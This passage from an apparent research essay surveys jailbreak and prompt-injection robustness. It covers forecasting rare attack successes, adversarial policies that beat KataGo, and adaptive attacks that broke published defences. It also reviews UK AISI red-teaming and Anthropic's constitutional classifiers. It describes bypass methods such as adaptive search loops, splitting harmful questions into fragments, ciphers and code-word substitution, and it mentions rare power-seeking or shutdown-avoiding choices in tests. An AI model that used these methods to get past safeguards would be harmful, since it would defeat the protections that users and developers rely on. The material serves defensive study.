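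### The worst query in a hundred thousand

Instead of altering one request, an attacker can write thousands of different ones and keep the best. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how effective the best would be. They start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If someone sends n queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, once each, the chance of at least one failure is

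1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The retry formula also applies when queries have different chances of working. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one success could be high even when no single query was likely to work.

A developer might test 1,000 queries before release, while the public sends billions. The most dangerous of those billions is probably not in the test. But the test contains some information about it, because many queries that seem to fail have a small chance of working, and the largest of these chances grow in a regular way as the sample grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample, describes this growth.

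To use it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls in nearly a straight line, u − vψ. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The best of n queries should sit where the share above it is 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = (u + log n)/v

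Converted back into a probability, this is

p_max(n) = exp(−c · n^(−1/v)), with c = exp(−u/v)

In an invented example, the best of 100 queries works once in 10,000 attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 100. The formula then predicts that the best of 10,000 will work one time in ten, and the best of 100,000 about one time in three. So a developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw none succeed more than 1% of the time would have little reason to be reassured.

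Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how effective the most effective query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. The simpler method relies on typical queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

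Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for telltale keywords. In that test, the method correctly predicted three times in four whether any query would work more than half the time.

The same approach works without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant. They then forecast what share would lead the model to choose options like seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Scale alone can therefore expose rare failures. But if one set of instructions in 100,000 causes a failure, it affects one business in 100,000, while an attacker who finds the equivalent query can use it every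 time and share it with others.

The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, but Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may adjust their queries in response to the model. They also checked the forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, which is much smaller than the increase from a thousand test queries to billions of real ones. The forecast is probably better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the risk from a determined attacker.

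### A defender with ten thousand times the testing

Developers can search for failures too, usually with far more money than attackers. An attacker's persistence would not matter if developers found every weakness first, but *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses a simple example to explain why even a huge advantage in testing may not be enough.

He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure on average once in a billion hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has dozens of staff with PhDs, the source code and the help of allied governments, so he can test for 10 million hours a year.

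A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours produce one failure every 1,000 hours between them, so Paddy finds about one bug in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in the same time and would have a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. His own assumptions give smaller numbers:

10,000,000 hours × 1,000,000 bugs ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 10,000 bugs

Ten thousand bugs is 1% of the million, so there is only about a 1% chance that Brian has found Paddy's. Anderson's printed figures would require 100 million hours of testing a year. Correcting them makes his argument stronger. He expected Brian to find Paddy's bug after ten years, but at the correct rate Brian would have only about a 10% chance by then, and Paddy would have found about nine more bugs. Brian would need around a century for his chance of finding the first one to be well above 50%.

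Paddy can use any bug, so he needs about as many hours as the whole program takes to fail once. Brian has to find the particular bug that Paddy found, so he needs about as many hours as that one bug takes to appear. Because the program has a million bugs, Brian needs about a million times as many hours as Paddy. He has only 10,000 times as many, which is a hundred times too few.

In his later paper on open and closed systems, Anderson repeated the example with a defender who has a million hours in total. That defender would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the attacker's bug first.

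Ordinary users would barely notice Brian's work. After a year in which he removed 10,000 bugs, the program would fail once every 1,010 hours instead of once every 1,000. This is more likely with a program that customers have already tested heavily, because developers will have fixed the common bugs customers complained about, leaving many rare ones.

The example assumes that there are many separate exploitable bugs and that both sides find them at random. Anderson discussed ways to overcome the defender's disadvantage, such as removing many bugs with a single fix. It is not obvious how to count bugs in a language model, where one round of training may change the response to thousands of related prompts. If such repairs carry over to many related prompts, the defender's task is much smaller than Brian's. Researchers have to measure how far repairs carry over, and they have done this most thoroughly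 with the board game Go.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. A player can capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. Go programs have been far better than any human for years. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It can also search ahead before each move, and more search normally makes it stronger.

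Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. An ordinary Go program improves by playing copies of itself. The adversaries instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, so their training did not push them to become good at Go in general. They could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but had no access to its weights.

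One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked the program into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, using 14% as much computation as training KataGo had. This adversary found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough positions to play well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer,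 the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

The adversary beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs. Measuring KataGo's performance against normal opponents would not have revealed this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had ever exploited the flaw. Ordinary use is very good at exposing common failures, but it had not revealed a rare one that could make KataGo lose almost every game.

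Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to exploit it by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

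KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. With this training, a version of KataGo eventually beat the original adversary in all 50 test games while using only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo, even when KataGo used much more search. The adversary still used a ring, but formed it slightly differently.

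Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, made a more systematic attempt at defence. They tested later versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on the dangerous positions. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and the program then trained against it. Finally, they built a new program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. New adversaries beat all of them:

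| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long, stretched ring | 512 | 81% |
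| Transformer network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attacks were variations on a trick the defenders already knew about. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn to avoid them. The programs learned to recognize the examples in their training without grasping what the examples had in common. This makes it less likely, at least in Go, that one repair will cover thousands of related failures. A network that combines the old and new designs has not clearly solved the problem either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests one such network against the original ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

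Robustness should be relatively easy to achieve in Go, because players have a limited set of legal moves and better defences don't make a program less useful. A chatbot that refuses more requests, by contrast, will annoy some honest customers. But the experiments also favoured the attacker, who could practise against a frozen copy for as long as necessary without anyone noticing. A company that watches for attacks and updates its model would be a harder target.

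The defences did make attacks harder. The stretched ring, for example, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. The main obstacle was finding enough attacks to train on. Over the nine rounds, searching for attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. By the end, the program beat nearly every earlier adversary almost every time, but it still lost to adversaries trained after its own training had finished.

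## What happens when attackers adapt to each defence?

Finding a weakness in a fixed system mainly takes enough attempts. Once a developer repairs the weakness, a determined attacker changes the attack, so past attempts become a poor guide to future ones. Each time defenders trained the Go program KataGo against one attack, they then met another.

Attackers respond to a repair by looking for another weakness, but ordinary users don't. Suppose a chatbot has five weaknesses, each of which causes one failure per million ordinary conversations. An attacker can exploit the easiest for $50 and the others for $60, $70, $80 and $5,000. If the developer fixes the easiest one, accidental failures fall by a fifth, but the attacker switches to the next one and pays $60 instead of $50.

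If weakness i causes failures at rate E_i and costs c_i to exploit, ordinary users encounter failures at a rate equal to the sum of all the E_i, while an attacker needs to spend only the smallest c_i. Every repair reduces the sum, but it raises the minimum only if it removes the cheapest weakness, and then only to the cost of the next cheapest. In the example, the first three repairs cut accidental failures by 60% and raise the attacker's cost by $30, while the fourth raises that cost to $5,000.

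Patching can work against an attacker, but the benefit may come late and all at once, or never, depending on how many easily exploited weaknesses remain and whether one repair closes several of them. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that developers often respond to a new jailbreak by adding a filter or training the model against that specific attack. This protects users from the reported attack, but it gives outsiders little evidence of how much effort the next attack will take, especially when the developer changes the model without announcing it.

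### Twelve defences, attacked by people who knew how they worked

In the best-known test of adaptation, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025; later published at USENIX Security 2026), 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of old attacks or general-purpose attack software not adjusted to the defence. With adapted attacks, the researchers achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

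Their attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each one came to working, selects the most promising, and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would help, so they require access to the model itself.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for progress.
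- Search methods keep a pool of past attempts and have a language model produce variations on the better ones, roughly as a breeder would.
- Human attackers do the same thing by thinking about what went wrong.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they expected to work best. Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work, such as reading email or booking travel, and comes across planted instructions. The attack software had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios. The AgentDojo attack success rates below are the share of scenarios in which the software found at least one injection that worked.

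| Type of defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions, or marks which text to trust | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filtering | Has a separate detector block suspicious text | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
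| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that an injection should disturb | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

The most quoted contrast comes from two prompting defences: Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and the adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. But the lowest static figures came from models that already resisted those attacks without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence. Spotlighting hardly worked even against static attacks, so its failure against the adaptive search is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation.

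PIGuard and MELON each reduced the success rate of static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. Adaptive attackers, who could look for other attacks, then succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON.

MELON is also easier to attack when the attacker has details of its design. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether the agent still takes the same actions, which would suggest that the data contains injected instructions. Against one model, attack software with no information about this check succeeded in 76% of scenarios. When the researchers described the check to the software, it soon found injections that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

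Some models were much harder to attack than others. No static attack worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The adaptive search broke it in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believed a larger budget would have raised these figures, though most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

In some cases the defences did force attackers to make more attempts. The median successful search took 13 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, it took 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. These medians understate the increase because they leave out searches that never succeeded. Even so, an attacker with a script can easily make 110 attempts. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

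#### Five hundred people and $20,000 in prizes

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections by hand and watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded. The organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Every challenge was beaten at least once, although on a few the success rate of submissions was so low that it rounds to zero.

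People and software both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the software in 69%. Most of this difference comes from having hundreds of people try. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the software, and the other two did worse than the software. The software also had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run, so more runs would probably have narrowed the gap.

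The share of submissions that succeeded sometimes went up when a defence was present. On one model it was 29% without Spotlighting and 44% with it. On another model, MELON cut the rate from 11% to 0.4%. These percentages mix skilled attackers with people who submitted junk, so they are a rough guide at best. MELON's result also shows how an average can mislead, because stopping 249 of every 250 submissions is impressive by the standards of reliability, but participants still got past the defence.

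#### What the attackers were allowed to do

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers generous terms because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. In their view, a defence does not offer real security if it can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. This is the normal standard in cryptography, where a good cipher would withstand all the computers on Earth. A company that only needs to make an attack cost more than it is worth can reasonably use a lower standard, and should care more about the number of attempts an attack takes than its final success rate.

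Real attackers also get less feedback. The attack software had access to a detector's confidence scores, and nobody stopped it after dozens of suspicious attempts. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what an agent did after reading them. Mattis knew his LinkedIn trick had worked because he received a flan recipe by email, but an attacker whose injection fails usually gets no response. Jailbreakers work in conditions closer to the experiment's because they can read the model's replies, at least until the company closes their accounts.

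Nasr and colleagues also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because they used different tests, models and attacks for different defences. They left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is strong evidence that published defences were much weaker than their inventors had reported, but it did not test what happens when the inventors revise their defences in response.

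### Separating adaptation from persistence

Compared with a static attack, an adaptive one usually involves feedback, more attempts and more computing power. By the retry formula, extra attempts alone should produce more successes, so a jump in success rate from 1% to 95% does not show how much the feedback contributed.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. It used 21 scenarios in which an AI system does a job, such as reviewing a paper or sorting support tickets, while an attacker controls part of what it reads. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered every earlier attempt and reply, while the defender remembered none of them.

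In the first round, the attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4, and they beat Gemini in 1% of contests. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded at least once in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) Repeated attempts could explain much of this increase. An attacker who made fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time, close to the 16.8% against Gemini.

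A smaller experiment tested whether attackers gain from learning as well as from repetition by giving two kinds of attacker 15 attempts each. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those who started from scratch each time won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the attacker may really have repaired the code that the defender approved, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. With only 36 contests, the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 10%. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that attackers benefit from learning about a defence as well as from trying repeatedly.

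The successful attacks were fairly specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, the inputs worked again 67% of the time against the same model, but only 12% of the time against the other two. This helps explain why static tests look so reassuring, since they reuse old attacks that were mostly developed against other systems. However, inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 replays.

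The same researchers tried to repair the defender by adding a paragraph that told it to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. They then let attackers adapt to the repaired version. Across six scenarios, the share of contests attackers won fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where attackers had won by inventing an authority, their wins fell from 23 of 90 to none, even after 15 rounds of adaptation. In a scenario where the defender had to keep a password secret, attackers won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the repair.

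This complicates the idea that a patch only redirects an attacker. Someone who needed the AI reviewer to accept a particular paper had lost the attack, at least for 15 rounds, though someone who would settle for any success could move on to the password. The models also had different weaknesses. In a larger repeat of the experiment, attackers extracted the secret from Opus in half of 60 contests and from Gemini in 5%, while the fake authority worked on Gemini in 43% and never on Opus. An attacker who can choose among targets and goals will get much better results than any model's average.

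Defenders also benefit from memory. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember earlier attempts, attackers succeeded in 31% of 54 contests, down from 57%. The rate fell to 15% when the attacker was also given instructions suited to a continuing conversation. A defender can treat the fourteenth request more cautiously if it has a record of the previous thirteen. The attacker can avoid this by opening a new conversation for each attempt, unless the company links the attempts to one person.

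#### A model hardened against known attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released this version of the model three months earlier, with improved defences. It resisted known injections much better than its predecessor, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

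CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. It also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, so an attacker would not have needed to know much about the agent's job.

Both measurements used the same model, so only the attacks had changed. Testing the old and new versions of Sonnet on known attacks would have correctly shown that Anthropic had made progress against those attacks, but anyone relying on that comparison would have badly underestimated what a few skilled people could do to the new version.

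In a separate test, CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every case had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have succeeded in practically all of them, so the remaining fifth must have included cases in which the attack hardly ever worked. An attacker would need a different attack for those cases.

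#### An average gap of 16 points

A wider comparison found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each of seven defences, using two small open models. Averaged over both models, the success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. The gap was larger on Qwen3-4B, where the rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

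He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, because adaptive attacks take so much computation. They selected those 40 because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, so some of the gap comes from easier targets. The undefended Qwen model gives a rough idea of how much, because its figure rose from 46% to 57.5% even though it had no added defence for the attacker to get around.

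The defences behind this average also differed widely. Prompt Sandwiching did about equally badly against static and adaptive attacks, with attack success rates of 25.5% and 27.5%. The rate rose from 6% to 50% for PIGuard, from 6% to 30% for MELON, and from 5% to 25% for MetaSecAlign. The defences with the best static scores worsened the most, so a buyer who relied on those scores would have chosen the products whose scores were most misleading.

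### A decade of broken image defences

The same thing happened earlier with programs that recognize images. About a decade before chatbots became popular, researchers discovered that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make such a program mistake one object for another. Many defences were proposed, and other researchers kept breaking them, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered images. Carlini is also a lead author on *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr and colleagues complain that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image defences were ten years earlier.

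Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that even the simplified image problem was still largely unsolved, although it was unusually well suited to a solution. Researchers agreed on exactly how much an attacker could alter each pixel, and success meant a wrong label, which a computer can check. They also had cheap software that found damaging changes better than any person could.

Language models are arguably harder to defend than image models. A jailbreaker can write anything, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Automatic search also works less well on text than on pixels, so people still find many of the best attacks by hand. A developer who cannot generate the worst attacks automatically will struggle to train against them. Image researchers had years of money and attention and did not solve their version of the problem, which counts against the idea that more of both will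 soon protect language models. But they were trying to defend against every possible small change to a picture, whereas a chatbot company only has to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

One defence for images, *adversarial training*, held up fairly well. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to resist the attacks that succeed. According to Nasr and colleagues, this gave meaningful robustness only when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead trained models on attacks prepared in advance.

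### Training against an attacker that adapts

In 2026, several groups trained defenders against attackers that adapt. The obvious way to do this can go wrong. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues had a language model learn to write successful injections and added its output to a defender's training data. The attacking model found a couple of formulas that worked and kept producing variations on them. After training, the average success rate of static attack types the defender had not seen fell from 33% to 20%. But one of those types succeeded more often than before, and an adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases.

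RETA, a method from He and colleagues, therefore rewards the attacking model for variety as well as success. It keeps a list of the strategies the attacker has already used and gives a larger reward for strategies the list does not cover. The defender then trains on the successful attacks. It is rewarded for ignoring the planted instruction, finishing the user's task, and reasoning about whether each action follows from the user's request. The last reward is meant to make the defender focus less on whether text looks like an attack, because an attacker can always reword the text but cannot change the user's request.

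Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded in an average of 2.9% of cases against a Qwen model trained this way, down from 32% with no defence. On a Llama model the rate fell from 14% to 3.8%. The most effective single attack succeeded against the Qwen model in 7.5% of cases. The same attack succeeded in 50% of cases against a Qwen model trained only on static attacks, and in 17.5% against one trained on the generated attacks but without the reasoning and separate rewards. This suggests that the adaptive attacker accounted for much of the improvement.

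These large improvements came with little loss of usefulness. The trained Qwen model completed 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training. Under adaptive attack, it finished the user's task 56% of the time, compared with 69% for MetaSecAlign, partly because it sometimes refused to use information that the task required. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly described an instruction as untrustworthy and then carried it out.

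The evidence is still thin. Each adaptive attack had 40 cases, so 7.5% means three successes, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The models were small, and no human attackers took part. The main search attack had 200 attempts per case, a quarter of what Nasr and colleagues allowed, although most of their searches had levelled off by 200 attempts.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker could revise its injections halfway through a task, and the defender trained against its current and past versions. This reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%. Most of the improvement came from the next step, which trained the defender to imitate stronger models that had completed tasks safely under attack and reduced the rate to 0.2%.

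*CoER*'s 0.2% result comes from a test against an attacker that revised its injections during each task but had stopped learning before the test. Zhang and colleagues used the same frozen attacker against every defender, which made the comparison fair but did not test the final defender rigorously. The result is comparable to the defended Go program's record against its earlier adversaries, not against the new ones that later beat it.

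*CoDeL* (2026) describes a similar defender and a harder test, in which the attack software adjusted its injections to the finished defence. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against MetaSecAlign, the strongest alternative. In a second adaptive test, they succeeded 12.4% of the time against the *CoDeL* defender. These rates are low by the standards of 2025 but much higher than 0.2%, and the difference is at least consistent with what happened in Go.

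Training of this kind now takes little compute, at least for small models. *SecPO* (2026) reports that training an eight-billion-parameter model with an attack search inside the training loop took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. That is 288 chip-hours, a tiny amount for a large AI company, although its own models are far bigger. A language model generates the attacks used in training, so the defence may still not cover attacks that a person would think of.

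JBShield looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, and its inventors reported that in some settings no attacks got through. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack to keep those signs below the alarm threshold, and it succeeded up to 53% of the time. They noticed that the successful prompts left a different trace across several layers of the model, so they built a new detector around that trace and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack on the new detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Other attackers may do better, since Derya and Sunar designed both the detector and the attacks on it. Still, such an increase in computation is the kind of result a defender needs, provided it holds up against the next round of attacks.

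## Is resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection improving?

If jailbreaks are a temporary engineering gap, each generation of models should take more effort to break than the last, and skilled attackers should eventually start to fail. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since 2023, has the longest public record of trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, supports the first prediction for some models and some kinds of harm. It does not support the second, because the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

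### From ten minutes to seven hours

Davies, who leads the institute's red team, measures a model's resistance by how long his team takes to break it. In December 2025, he reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours between two models released six months apart. Both attacks were attempts to get help with misusing biology. For the first model, an expert only had to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the second, the team had to invent a new one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

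Two models are limited evidence of a trend. The institute does not name them, so some of the difference may come from which companies made them rather than from progress between the two dates. Davies calls time a rough metric, since it depends on who is attacking and how lucky they are. But his team became more skilled as it worked, so the increase would probably have been even larger if its skill had stayed constant.

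Progress has been very uneven. The team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took five hours to break and others took 30 minutes. Companies have added monitoring specifically for biological requests, and the institute suggests that a subject is easier to defend when it has few legitimate uses. Few customers would be affected by a filter on questions about making a virus more dangerous, but many programmers have legitimate reasons to ask about software vulnerabilities.

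In data the institute analysed from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in the models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figure is weak evidence about biology in particular. Still, it counts against the idea, which some researchers had hoped was true, that models would resist manipulation better simply by becoming more capable. Davies instead credits deliberate investment, such as separate filters and extra training.

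The institute was still jailbreaking models in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is slightly less than the seven hours for biology, but hacking requests are harder to defend against, and requests outside biology had taken only ten minutes on the model Davies described in 2025. This is weak evidence that strong protection has spread to a second subject, because the comparison involves different models and perhaps different requests.

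OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed that summer. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as developing software exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. OpenAI patched the specific attacks that the institute reported.

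GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that resisted every static attack in FAR.AI's July test. The fixes may explain part of that result, but FAR.AI's attacks, unlike the institute's, did not adapt to the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the US government shut down access to the other model, Claude Fable 5, days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to hacking. A model with no known universal jailbreak can therefore still fail in a way that matters.

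Other companies are further behind. FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 simple techniques, and Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subjects. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations and 385 of 500 expert-built ones met this standard. From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built combinations that worked for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. This matches the institute's finding that defences improve first where a company chooses to spend.

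### Filters trained from a list of rules

The institute attributes part of the progress on biology to extra defences around the model, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. A classifier here is a second, usually smaller AI model that checks whether a conversation is harmful.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic built two classifiers, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Staff first wrote a "constitution", a list of what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what is not, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then wrote many example requests and answers of both kinds. Software translated some of these into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the classifiers on the results. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic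 can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break an early prototype, for a prize of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

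In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful tricks included writing in ciphers and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

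Participants had two advantages over a real attacker. Grading software told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

#### The 2026 version

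*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general ways around the original design. An attacker could split a harmful question into fragments, scatter them through something innocent such as computer code, and ask the model to reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or code words, which look harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer.

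These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA's hardest questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with another. A filter can therefore reduce the harm from an attack it fails to stop. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find a third that lowers accuracy even less.

Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Red-teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours each to discover. They found two in 226,000 queries against the new one, including one universal jailbreak that took 100 hours. The rate per query roughly halved, but testers would have found two or fewer about one time in five even if the new design were no better than the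 old.

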